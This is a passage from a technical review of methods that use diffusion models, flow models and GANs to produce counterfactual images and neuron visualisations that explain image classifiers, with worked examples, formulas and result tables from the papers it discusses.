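$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_t$ goes from a slightly grainy picture to pure noise. A neural network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often over hundreds of steps.

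A flow model moves from noise to data along a smooth path. In *flow matching*, a common way to train one, each example pairs a noise sample $z_0$ with a data point $z_1$. The network receives a point on the line between them, $(1-t)z_0 + tz_1$, and learns to predict the velocity $z_1 - z_0$. Many lines pass close to any one point, so the network learns their average velocity there. Following the velocities from $t=0$ to $t=1$ turns noise into data, and following them backwards turns data into noise.

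In both designs, the starting noise has as many dimensions as the data, and no single dimension represents an attribute such as glasses. One could change the denoising network's hidden layers, but the network runs again at every step with different activations. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that methods that steer generation with a classifier, or alter parts of the latent space during generation, must recompute their edits at each step and don't yield reusable directions.

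### Searching for an image instead of changing a unit

An intervention changes a unit and measures the effect, whereas a counterfactual search starts with a new label and looks for an image to which the classifier assigns that label. The image should also look real and stay close to the original.

These requirements can bring in changes that the classifier ignores. For the toy classifier $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the data, a probability of 0.88 requires $x_1 = 1$. The closest such image to a starting image of $(0, 0)$ is $(1, 0)$, but $(1, 0.9)$ is about eight times as likely under the data. A search that weighs closeness against realism will end somewhere between the two, so $x_2$ changes too. Setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately would show that only $x_1$ affects the classifier.

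### Steering the denoising with a classifier

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced DiME, an early method that adds some noise to a photograph and then removes it while steering towards the new label. An ordinary classifier has learned from clean images and can't be trusted on half-denoised ones, so DiME generates a clean image at every step and applies the classifier to that. This takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual image, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026).

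Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use a cheaper estimate, which comes from rearranging the mixing formula:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For example, if $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, a pixel of 0.5 with noise of 1 becomes $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the clean pixel is $(1.0 - 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575$. The method then works as follows:

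1. Add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point, step 100 of 200, so that its rough layout survives.
2. Estimate the clean image and compute the gradient that raises the classifier's score for the target class.
3. Compute a second gradient, which reduces the total pixel difference from the original.
4. Rescale both gradients to length 1, combine them with weights of 0.1 and 0.15, and shift the next denoising step in that direction.
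5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The rescaling lets the same two weights work for different images and classifiers. An earlier method, Blended Diffusion, needed separate tuning for each image.

With an ordinary classifier, however, these steps tend to produce adversarial examples. One ladybird photograph reached a score of 0.99 for "weevil" with hardly any visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, whose gradients look more like parts of objects. They use the second classifier's gradient if it lies within 30° of the first's, and otherwise rotate it until it does. A small enough step in the resulting direction still raises the first classifier's score.

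This makes the changes visible but harder to attribute. After a 30-degree rotation, a step of length 1 has a component of 0.87 along the first classifier's gradient and a component of 0.5 at right angles to it, which comes from the robust classifier. Some of the weevil's features in the picture may therefore come from the robust classifier rather than the classifier being explained. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) drops the robust classifier. It uses a visual explanation method to pick the region to edit, and combines a pruned version of the classifier's own gradient with a diffusion model.

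Augustin and colleagues compared their method with Blended Diffusion and with a direct search over pixels. Lower scores are better for LPIPS, which measures closeness to the original, and for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures realism. The last three columns give the share of images that 20 participants judged to have each property.

| Method | LPIPS | Mean target score | FID | Meaningful change | Realistic | Subtle |
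|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.932 | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Pixel search | 0.20 | 0.945 | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.58 | 0.825 | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

Participants rated Blended Diffusion most realistic, but they could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class. The comparison used a robust classifier, which doesn't need a second classifier, so these results don't test the rotated gradients. For ordinary classifiers, the evidence is mostly example images.

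Using a diffusion model greatly increases coverage. One diffusion model, trained without class labels, worked for classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier. The diffusion model also avoids one objection to StylEx because it doesn't receive the classifier's answer as an input. But it produces a finished picture instead of a list of attributes. When the target was a church or a stupa, the pictures made for three different classifiers all had new roofs and towers, and they don't show whether the roof alone would have been enough to change the classifier's decision.

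### Separating the class from everything else

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the information in an image into a class-related part and a residual part. For a handwritten digit, the class-related part is which digit it is and the residual part is the writing style. A good counterfactual image changes the digit and keeps the style.

They argue that the two usual kinds of latent space both make this difficult. An ordinary VAE or GAN has a *flattened* space, in which one code mixes digit and style. A search through it follows the classifier's gradient, which can fade before the code reaches the target class. With ten digits, the search may also pass through several wrong ones on the way. It tends to stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, where an image classified as a 6 may lack the features of a real 6.

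A conditional generator receives the label separately, so its *structured* latent space encodes only the style, and swapping the label changes the digit at once. But there is no continuous path from one class to another, so the method can't search for images near the decision boundary. The method also needs a new generator for every classifier.

LeapFactual keeps an existing generator and trains a flow between its latent codes and random noise. The flow network also receives the classifier's label, so it learns a separate path for each class. Suppose each code is a single number, normally distributed around −2 in class A and around 2 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The flow for A shifts noise down by 2, and the flow for B shifts it up by 2. To turn an A with code −1.5 into a B, the method runs A's flow backwards, which gives 0.5, and then runs B's flow forwards, which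 gives 2.5. Cao and colleagues call these steps *lifting* and *landing*. The new code is 0.5 above the average for B, just as the original was 0.5 above the average for A.

Every class's flow starts from the same noise distribution, so after lifting, a position in the noise carries no information about the class. Cao and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the information lost in lifting is exactly the class information that the label supplies.

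A complete leap replaces the class and may change the image more than necessary. LeapFactual takes many partial leaps and stops when the label changes. In the example, the code would move up from −1.5 in small steps and stop just past 0, if that is where the boundary lies. An optional second stage, *injection*, keeps adding information about the target class by taking a larger step when landing than when lifting. Cao and colleagues call the resulting counterfactual images "reliable" because the images are meant to belong to the target class even if the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place.

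The results below are for Morpho-MNIST, a version of the MNIST digit images with shape measurements. Errors are relative changes in the digit's area and stroke thickness, compared with the re-encoded image.

| Method | Reached target label | Area error | Thickness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search in a flattened space | 82.8% | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| Conditional generator | 94.2% | 0.256 | 0.086 |
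| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 0.230 | 0.090 |

The face experiment used codes from StyleGAN3, with the image–text model CLIP standing in for a human judge deciding whether a face was smiling. Five partial leaps gave the desired label for 70.6% of 1,024 images, and twenty gave it for 99.3%. The LPIPS distance rose only from 0.149 to 0.180, compared with 0.555 for random pairs of faces. The method needs only labels from the classifier, not gradients, so a person could replace CLIP.

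In a third test, on photographs of galaxies, a classifier trained on a fifth of the real data was 81.1% accurate, compared with 85.3% for one trained on all of it. Adding a full set of ordinary LeapFactual images to the smaller training set, labelled with their target classes, reduced accuracy to 79.7%, while adding images made with injection raised it to 82.4%. This supports the claim that injected images are better examples of their class. It is less clear that they are better explanations of the classifier, because an image that has just crossed a misplaced boundary reveals that the boundary is misplaced.

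The flow also treats any feature that correlates with the label as class-related. Suppose each code in the example has a second number that the classifier ignores, averaging −1 in class A and 1 in class B. A complete leap from A to B also raises this number by 2. Partial leaps reduce this side effect but don't remove it. Because the flow only moves codes, the sharpness of the images still depends on the VAE or GAN that generates them. Cao and colleagues note that training the flow takes much more computation for larger latent spaces, such as those of diffusion models.

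### Turning one property up gradually

A diffusion model can also make a change the experimenter specifies in advance. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, WACV 2026) gives an image-editing model an instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise with and without the instruction and multiplies the difference by a number called the *guidance scale*. Raising the scale from 1 to 15 gradually darkens the fur, and the classifier labels each version.

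Their score is the average steepness of the classifier's output $F$ along this series of $n$ images $I_x$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|$$

A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step. Taking absolute values prevents opposite changes from cancelling. For example, an age classifier might rate a young person as older when brown hair turns grey, then as younger again when it turns platinum white. Comparing only the first and last images would miss this. Noise can also produce steep changes, so Penzel and Denzler compare the score with 10,000 random reorderings of the same outputs.

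They trained three classifiers of cats and dogs: one on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of one light-coloured dog, both biased classifiers changed their answer and the unbiased one did not. The scores differed little, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The score therefore shows that fur colour affects the output, but the label change distinguishes the biased classifiers from the unbiased one here. Darkening the background instead gave scores of at most 0.0006.

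Over many images, the score was 84.3% and 82.2% accurate at predicting whether an edit would change a biased classifier's output, compared with 67.7% and 67.1% for the best of six heat-map methods. This comparison gives the score an advantage because it is calculated from the same outputs whose changes it predicts.

The most convincing test doesn't use a diffusion model. In a public collection of skin photographs, coloured patches stuck to the skin appear mainly beside harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler themselves gradually blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, so there is little doubt about what changed. For one network architecture, the score was 0.0053 after training on biased data and 0.0006 after training on data without patches. On average, the biased network's answer changed from melanoma to harmless mole.

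A text instruction gives less certain control over the edit. The editing model may change something else along with the fur, and equal increases in guidance may not darken the fur by equal amounts. The experimenter also has to think of the property first, as with labelled concepts.

### Reflecting the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, start from the classifier's decision boundary instead of the generator. The activations of the last hidden layer form a list $z$, and the boundary between two classes is a flat surface, $w^\top z + b = 0$. Their method moves $z$ straight towards this surface and out the other side, as if towards its mirror image:

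$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

At $k=0.5$ the list reaches the boundary, and at $k=1$ it reaches its reflection across the boundary. The logit for the new class against the old one is $(1-2k)$ times its original value, so the target probability for each picture is known before the picture is generated. If the logit starts at −2, the probability of the new class is 0.12 at $k=0$, 0.50 at $k=0.5$, 0.73 at $k=0.75$ and 0.88 at $k=1$.

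A decoder trained against a discriminator, as in a GAN, then generates an image for each value of $k$. The classifier's last layer lacks fine detail, so the decoder also uses information from earlier layers. Chowdhury and colleagues run the classifier on each generated image to check its label, which Gat and colleagues did not do.

All the MNIST pictures made just past the boundary got the intended label, and 99% kept it after blurring, which should destroy changes too fine to see. For C3LT, the strongest competing method, the share fell from 100% to 79%. C3LT's pictures were also further from the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.25 against 0.17. But Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of their clothing and blood-cell pictures near the boundary as adversarial, although the blurring scores for those datasets are also 99%. Moving further, to $k=1$, made the changes larger and visible.

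The movement in the hidden layer is exactly the one that changes the decision most directly, but it generally changes many neurons at once. The decoder determines what the change looks like.

### Recovering separate directions

Some researchers have tried to give diffusion models something like StylEx's coordinates. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses activations inside the denoising network. It labels generated images with attribute classifiers, then derives a direction in the activations from images with and without an attribute. These directions can be entangled, so editing one attribute can also change another.

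*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) adds an encoder that gives the diffusion model a compact code. As in StylEx, the model is conditioned on the classifier's output and trained with an added classifier loss. DiffEx then learns a set of directions by *contrastive* training, which makes the effects of one direction similar across images and the effects of different directions dissimilar. A small network computes each direction from the image's code, so a direction can vary somewhat from image to image.

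They select directions much as AttFind selects coordinates, but measure effects in probability instead of logits. For a classifier of perceived gender, the strongest direction shortened the hair. For breast cancer cells treated with a toxic drug, one direction removed the cytoplasm and nearly all the nuclei, another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei, and a third pushed the nuclei together.

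These effects match what the drug does to real cells, which is evidence that the directions are biologically meaningful. The match is weaker evidence about the classifier, because the generator, like StylEx's, receives the classifier's output. In a second set of cell images, every direction scattered or gathered the same cell structure, the Golgi apparatus, so the contrastive training doesn't guarantee distinct attributes.

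Bourou and colleagues also compared their method with Global Counterfactual Directions, which derives a direction from a single image. For gender, Global Counterfactual Directions shifted the classifier's output more, but it changed several attributes together and produced worse images. Changing more attributes can easily increase the effect on the classifier while making it harder to tell which attribute caused it.

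Kazimi and colleagues use named attributes instead of learned directions. A vision–language model generates a hierarchy of attributes, such as "beard" with several styles of beard below it. A text-guided diffusion model edits one attribute at a time, and the method ranks attributes by the classifier's average score on the edited images. It tests subtypes only within the highest-scoring groups, which saves time but can miss an influential subtype in a low-scoring group.

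The method works on far more kinds of images than StylEx, which was limited to single faces, leaves or animals. It explained classifiers of meals, clothing and street scenes, and showed that adding a collar made a pet more likely to be classified as a dog. It can also edit attributes jointly. Changing lip colour or eye makeup alone had little effect on a classifier's age prediction for a face, but changing both shifted it strongly towards younger.

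The edits isolate the named attributes only moderately well. Fifty participants rated the isolation at an average of 3.16 out of 5 for birds and 3.20 for faces. In another study, 35 participants correctly identified the edited bird attribute 88.4% of the time with Kazimi and colleagues' images and 76.5% of the time with StylEx's. But participants saw the attribute's name only beside Kazimi and colleagues' images, so the difference is weak evidence about the images themselves. Some names are also too broad to explain much. For retinal scans, the top attribute was "glaucoma", which is a diagnosis rather than a visual cue.

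### When the generator suppresses an edit

Oueslati and colleagues put a concept bottleneck inside the diffusion model. The denoising network predicts named concepts such as "smiling", and the user overwrites one before the network continues. A mask computed from the concept's gradient limits the change to the relevant part of the image. Because the classifier is part of the generator, the method explains a purpose-built model rather than an existing one.

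When adding smiles to CelebA faces, the method made smaller edits than a version of Augustin and colleagues' method that works on compressed images. The average pixel change was 0.0156, compared with 0.0227 for their method, but a separate classifier detected the new smile slightly less often, in 97.9% of cases compared with 99.8%.

Adding beards to women gave a very different result. The older method changed the label in 74.8% of cases, with visible flaws, and the new one in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as a strength because the model preserves the correlations in its training data. But it is a serious problem for a causal explanation, because the beard mostly didn't appear, so we can learn almost nothing from the 1.3% about how a classifier would respond to a bearded woman. The same correlations can also cause changes the user didn't request. When the user switched a face to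 male, the model also removed makeup.

### Leaving out the generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* avoids these problems by editing pixels without a generative model. For each training scan that the classifier labels "tumour", a program masks regions to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. In the better of two versions, removing those pixels must also change the label. To explain a scan labelled "no tumour", the method finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour" and takes the pixel values from that scan's minimal set. It then shifts a small rectangle of the new scan towards those values, step by step, and tries a larger rectangle if the label doesn't change.

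Within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, this method changed the label of 85% of the brain scans, more than the GAN and diffusion methods did at such short distances. Within a distance of 0.48, it changed the label of 67% of the skin photographs. The GAN and diffusion methods changed more skin labels at larger distances, but sometimes by replacing the whole lesion. The GAN's images were also much more alike than the originals were, as if it had learned one standard picture of disease.

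The edited rectangle need not look like a tumour, because the paper's aim is to audit the classifier rather than depict disease. If a meaningless grey smudge is enough to make the classifier report a tumour, a diffusion model might hide that weakness by drawing a convincing tumour instead. The smudge shows where a small change is enough to change the label, but a doctor still has to work out whether its brightness, shape or position was responsible.

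## Can a generator show what one of the classifier's own neurons does?

Changing one of the classifier's own neurons doesn't produce a new image. To get an image, researchers can search for one that makes the neuron respond strongly, or change the neuron and have a generator translate the altered activations back into an image.

### Searching for an image that excites a neuron

*Activation maximisation* starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one neuron's activation. Without further constraints, the result is usually a pattern that excites the neuron but resembles no natural image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over a generator's codes instead of over pixels. If $G(y)$ is the image that the generator draws from code $y$, and $\Phi_h$ is the activation of neuron $h$, they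 look for

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.005$. The penalty, along with a cap on each number in the code, keeps the code close to those of real images.

A synthesised image can help show which part of a photograph a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to photographs of lawn mowers on grass, it may be responding to the mower or to the grass. If the synthesised image also contains grass, we can be more confident that grass helps to excite the neuron.

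The generator might also have added the grass itself. To test how far the generator determines the result, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of photographs altered by cutting them into quarters and shuffling them, swapping the colour channels, or blurring. They then used the same generator to produce images for all the output neurons. Neurons trained on altered photographs gave images that were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, so the generator does not make everything look like an ordinary photograph. This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but weaker evidence about grass, because the experiment didn't separate objects from the things that usually accompany them.

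A more basic weakness of activation maximisation is that it shows what excites a neuron but not what the neuron contributes to a decision. Suppose two neurons respond equally to grass, but the final layer gives the first a weight of 0.5 in the "lawn mower" logit and the second a weight of 0. The search would produce images of grass for both, although only the first affects the decision.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow progress of activation maximisation partly to images that are hard to interpret and so give little causal insight. Its method searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. People can then read the prompt as well as look at the images, but for a hidden neuron the search still maximises only activation.

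### Changing one neuron and drawing the result

The linear map of Wehrheim and colleagues makes it possible to start from a change in the neuron itself. Their main experiments use ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier with 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer, and StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can draw all the ImageNet classes from one latent space. The method works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 images per class that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. For each, record the GAN's code $w$ and the classifier's activations $r$.
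2. Fit a linear map from activations to codes, $\tilde w = Ar + b$, by least squares.
3. Take a new generated image and move one neuron in small steps between the lowest and highest values observed for it, leaving the other 2,047 as they were.
4. Send each altered list of activations through the map, and have the GAN draw the resulting code.
5. Divide the picture into parts, such as ears and legs, and measure how each part has changed.
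6. Run ResNet-50 on the new picture and record the new class probabilities.

Fitting the map is cheap, and neither the classifier nor the GAN needs retraining.

A linear map can work only if the two spaces have a similar structure. Wehrheim and colleagues found that both spaces separate the classes about equally well, and that images close together in one tend to be close in the other. They also sent unaltered activations through the map and compared the redrawn images with the originals. The redrawn images matched the originals much better than randomly selected images did, which is reassuring but not a demanding test.

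The resulting sequences were often easy to interpret. For example, one neuron affected cap size in several kinds of fungus, and others affected colour.

### One body part or several?

The sequences for 2,048 neurons are too many to inspect by eye, so Wehrheim and colleagues automated the measurements. They labelled the parts in five images per class, for some of the classes, and trained a small network to mark the same parts in other images. The network uses nine labels, and for each labelled part a program measures area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle, giving 45 numbers per image.

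To summarise whether a neuron changes one part or many, Wehrheim and colleagues use a score called *label sparsity*:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sqrt{k} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{k} - 1}$$

Here $x$ lists the changes in the $k$ measurements, $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the areas of nine parts, $k = 9$ and the score is $(3 - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2)/2$. The ratio is 1 if only one area changes, which gives a score of 1, and 3 if all nine change equally, which gives a score of 0.

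Suppose a neuron changes only the ears, by 4 units, and the snout, by 3. The sum is 7 and the root is 5, so the score is $(3 - 1.4)/2 = 0.8$. Now suppose the other seven parts also change by 1 unit each. The sum rises to 14 and the root to 5.66, and the score drops to 0.26. Small changes elsewhere can therefore lower the score a lot, even if they come only from errors in marking the parts. Wehrheim and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the median change over 100 images. The score also ignores the overall size of the changes. Changes of 0.04 and 0.03 give the same 0.8 as 4 and 3, so a neuron with almost no effect can still score as highly specific.

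Among dog breeds, a few neurons scored very high, but most did not. The highly specific ones lengthened the legs or ears, or enlarged the eyes. Changes to the snout, ears and head tended to occur together, while changes to the legs and body were easier to tell apart. Wehrheim and colleagues interpret the mixed cases as a sign of superposition. But a longer snout usually comes with a larger head, so these neurons need not be polysemantic, which would mean they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

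### Neurons that change the prediction

Wehrheim and colleagues call a neuron class-relevant if changing it alters the probability of the class by more than 0.15 on average. They examined five breeds: Chihuahua, Pug, Weimaraner, Schnauzer and Border Collie. Several neurons passed the threshold for only one breed, and a few for more than one. Changing the neuron shared by the most breeds altered visible features such as colour and snout length, and sometimes the predicted class. The changes in probability followed a similar pattern across neurons for the Chihuahua, Pug and Weimaraner.

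No single neuron had a comparable effect on the Border Collie. The evidence for this breed may be spread over many neurons, or the classifier may have been so confident in its Border Collie predictions that even a large fall in the logit barely changed the probability, as in the toy example at the start. Measuring the changes in logits would help distinguish these explanations.

The 0.15 threshold applies to ResNet-50's output for the new picture, which is not the same as the neuron's direct effect on the output. Only one linear layer follows these 2,048 neurons, so the direct effect can be calculated without a picture. If a neuron's weight for "Pug" is 0.1, raising the neuron by 3 adds exactly 0.3 to the Pug logit. But if the redrawn dog has a longer snout, the classifier processes a different image from the first layer onwards, and hundreds of neurons may change. The Pug logit might then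 fall by 2, despite the neuron's positive direct effect. Both numbers are informative, but a neuron can count as class-relevant because of what the GAN drew rather than because of its direct effect.

Visible changes can also fail to show what changed the classifier's decision. In another experiment, Wehrheim and colleagues gradually changed an image from one dog breed to another by adjusting all the neurons together. The pictures just before and just after the label changed looked the same, although the class probability had jumped. As a Pug became a Chihuahua, the ears kept growing after the label had changed, while brightness levelled off.

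### Why the picture also depends on the fitting data

The linearity of the map has a consequence that limits what the pictures can show. What follows is an inference from the formula, not a finding of Wehrheim and colleagues. Let $a_i$ be column $i$ of the matrix $A$. If neuron $i$ rises by $\delta$ and the others stay fixed, the code changes by

$$\Delta \tilde w = \delta\, a_i$$

The direction in which the neuron moves the code doesn't depend on the other activations, so it is the same for every image. Some of the consistency across classes, as with the fungus caps, is therefore built into the method. It isn't guaranteed, because the GAN may still render the same movement differently in different images.

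The column $a_i$ comes from a regression, and it can include features to which the neuron doesn't respond. Suppose ear length and snout length are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 among the generated dogs. Neuron 1 equals ear length. Neuron 2 equals snout length plus unrelated variation with a variance of 0.19. The GAN's code has one number for the ears and one for the snout, and the map has to predict both from the two neurons. The best predictions are

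$$\text{ears} = r_1, \qquad \text{snout} = 0.45\,r_1 + 0.50\,r_2$$

Neuron 2 measures the snout imprecisely, so the regression also uses neuron 1, which helps because long ears and long snouts go together. Raising neuron 1 by 1 then lengthens the ears by 1 and the snout by 0.45, and anyone looking at the pictures would conclude that neuron 1 represents both. If neuron 2 measured the snout exactly, the coefficients for neurons 1 and 2 would be 0 and 1, and the same change to neuron 1 would lengthen only the ears, even though neuron 1 is identical in both cases.

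This may have caused some of the overlap between snout, ears and head. A more flexible map would let the direction vary between images, but it would still learn from the same correlated data. Running the classifier on each redrawn picture would show whether the chosen neuron's activation had risen by the intended amount while the others did not change.

Wehrheim and colleagues name further limits. They analyse only generated images, because current generators don't capture the full variety of real images, and they assume that the classifier uses many of the features a GAN can generate. Their method doesn't yet extend to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep separate activations for each patch. The GAN's latent space isn't divided into matching regions.

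### Editing a photograph until the neuron responds

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) returns to searching for an image, but uses a diffusion model and, in one version, starts from a real photograph. Stable Diffusion, the generator, produces images from noise and a text description. With the sampler used, the same noise and text always give the same image, so the method can backpropagate from the neuron through the whole denoising process and adjust both inputs. It needs no map from the classifier to the generator.

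Visualising a neuron from scratch starts with a vision–language model, which lists the objects in the five training photographs that excite the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then draws eight images of each object, and the search begins from the object whose images activate the neuron most on average. The final images excited the neurons more than any training photograph did.

Generated images also show differences between neurons that would look alike if judged by photographs. In one classifier, four neurons responded to water, but each responded strongly only to a particular kind. The images generated for one of the four did not strongly excite the other three. Augustin and colleagues show only one concept for each neuron and don't try to find everything that excites it, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated things could seem to respond to only one.

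Their *neuron counterfactuals* come closer to showing a neuron's role in a decision. The method finds noise and text inputs that make the generator reproduce a photograph, then raises or lowers the neuron's activation while penalising changes to the main object. An earlier study of ResNet-50 had labelled certain neurons as spurious because they respond to something that accompanies the class rather than to the class itself. Raising the activation of one such neuron, linked to the class "fiddler crab", added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. A neuron linked to "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. These edits greatly changed the classifier's confidence in the animals while hardly changing the animals themselves.

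The earlier study's own images activated the neurons even more strongly, but they consisted mostly of artificial patterns and usually reduced confidence in the class, so activation is a poor measure of a neuron's contribution.

Augustin and colleagues also measured where in the edited images the neurons responded. For four spurious neurons, between 77% and 86% of the response lay outside the animal, compared with 31% to 50% for four neurons that the earlier study had linked to the animal. The two groups don't overlap, though eight neurons are a small sample and the penalty raises both sets of figures by pushing changes into the background.

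The change in confidence shows that the classifier uses sand, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect, because adding sand changes every neuron that responds to sand, and perhaps others. To isolate the neuron's effect, one could classify the edited photograph while holding that neuron at its value from the original photograph. This resembles ablation, which fixes a neuron at zero or at its mean.

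Stable Diffusion draws hands and feet badly, and if it can't draw some kind of image at all, the search can't reveal that a neuron responds to such images.

### Keeping the layout of the image

Each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer is an average over a 7 × 7 grid of positions, which removes much of the information about where things are. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, measured how this loss affects the images a diffusion model redraws from a classifier's activations. When the diffusion model received the full grid, the classifier's original top class was among its top five for 87% of the redrawn images, compared with 47% when the diffusion model received only the averages. The 47% doesn't apply to Wehrheim and colleagues' map, because they used a different generator and range of classes, but it suggests that much of the detail in a picture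 drawn from this layer comes from the generator.

To find out what a concept in the grid represents, Neukirch and colleagues reduce it to a quarter of its strength and redraw the image from the same random noise, so the noise can't account for the difference. In principle the concept can be a single neuron, but they demonstrate the method on groups of directions. For a classifier's "indigo bunting" class, the three concepts they tested corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because strengthened activations exceed any in the generator's training data. The method can also redraw images from SwinV2, a vision transformer.

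Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, work with vision transformers too, but change a learned feature instead of a neuron. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each patch's activations $h$ as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Multiplying feature $k$, with value $z_k$, by $\gamma$ changes the activations to

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the direction that the autoencoder learned for the feature. At $\gamma = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\gamma = 0$ the feature's contribution disappears. A decoder then draws the altered patches. As with the linear map, the direction is the same for every image, but here it lies in the network's own activations. Correlations in a map to a generator's code therefore can't bend it, though the autoencoder and the decoder have learned from data as well.

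Gu and colleagues tested whether the redrawn images help explain a feature. They gave a vision–language model different kinds of evidence about the feature, then asked it which of two similar photographs activates the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the model's accuracy for features of the vision transformer DINOv3.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
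|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus redrawn images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus redrawn images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

For birds and cars, the redrawn images improved the guesses by one or two percentage points. Adding photographs with low activation helped more. On ImageNet, the redrawn images made the guesses worse. The test measures only how well the evidence predicts a feature's activation, not what the feature contributes to a decision.

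An intervention can also produce a description. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) added one feature to the activations for a blank white image and had the attached language model describe the image. They examined the 300 features for which these descriptions differed most from those based on highlighted photographs. In one model, the photograph-based method wrongly described 125 background features as animals, for example calling a feature for branches a bird, while the blank-image method never did this.

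But the blank-image descriptions were less accurate overall. To score a description, Ferrando and colleagues had a diffusion model generate an image from it and checked how often that image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the model Gemma 3, the rate was 68% for descriptions from the blank image and 79% for those from highlighted photographs. Adding the feature to the activations for the highlighted photographs raised the rate to 84%.

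## Why can two equally good generators have different units?

In the earlier toy example, the generator produced the image $x = (z_1, z_2)$ from two independent standard normal units, and only $z_1$ affected the classifier, $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$. Now take another generator, whose units $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal, and which produces

$$x_1 = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{u_2-u_1}{\sqrt2}$$

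The second generator is the first with its code rotated by 45°. The code's coordinates are independent standard normals, so codes form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The two generators therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, and more data would not help anyone choose between them.

The two generators explain the classifier differently, however. With the other unit at 0, moving either $u_1$ or $u_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80. Two units are now responsible instead of one, although the classifier and the data haven't changed. The size of each unit's effect also now depends on the other unit, and averaged over the other unit's values, the probability rises only to 0.74. The information flow was 0.23 nats from $z_1$. It is now about 0.10 nats from each new unit, but still 0.23 nats from the two together.

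### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem isn't special to two units or to normal distributions. Suppose a code $z$ has at least two units and they are independent, with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ have both of these properties:

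- $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.
- $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$, almost everywhere. Changing any one unit of $z$ therefore changes every unit of $f(z)$.

The proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each unit's value by the fraction of its distribution that lies below that value. Each unit is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform value into the standard normal value with the same fraction below it.
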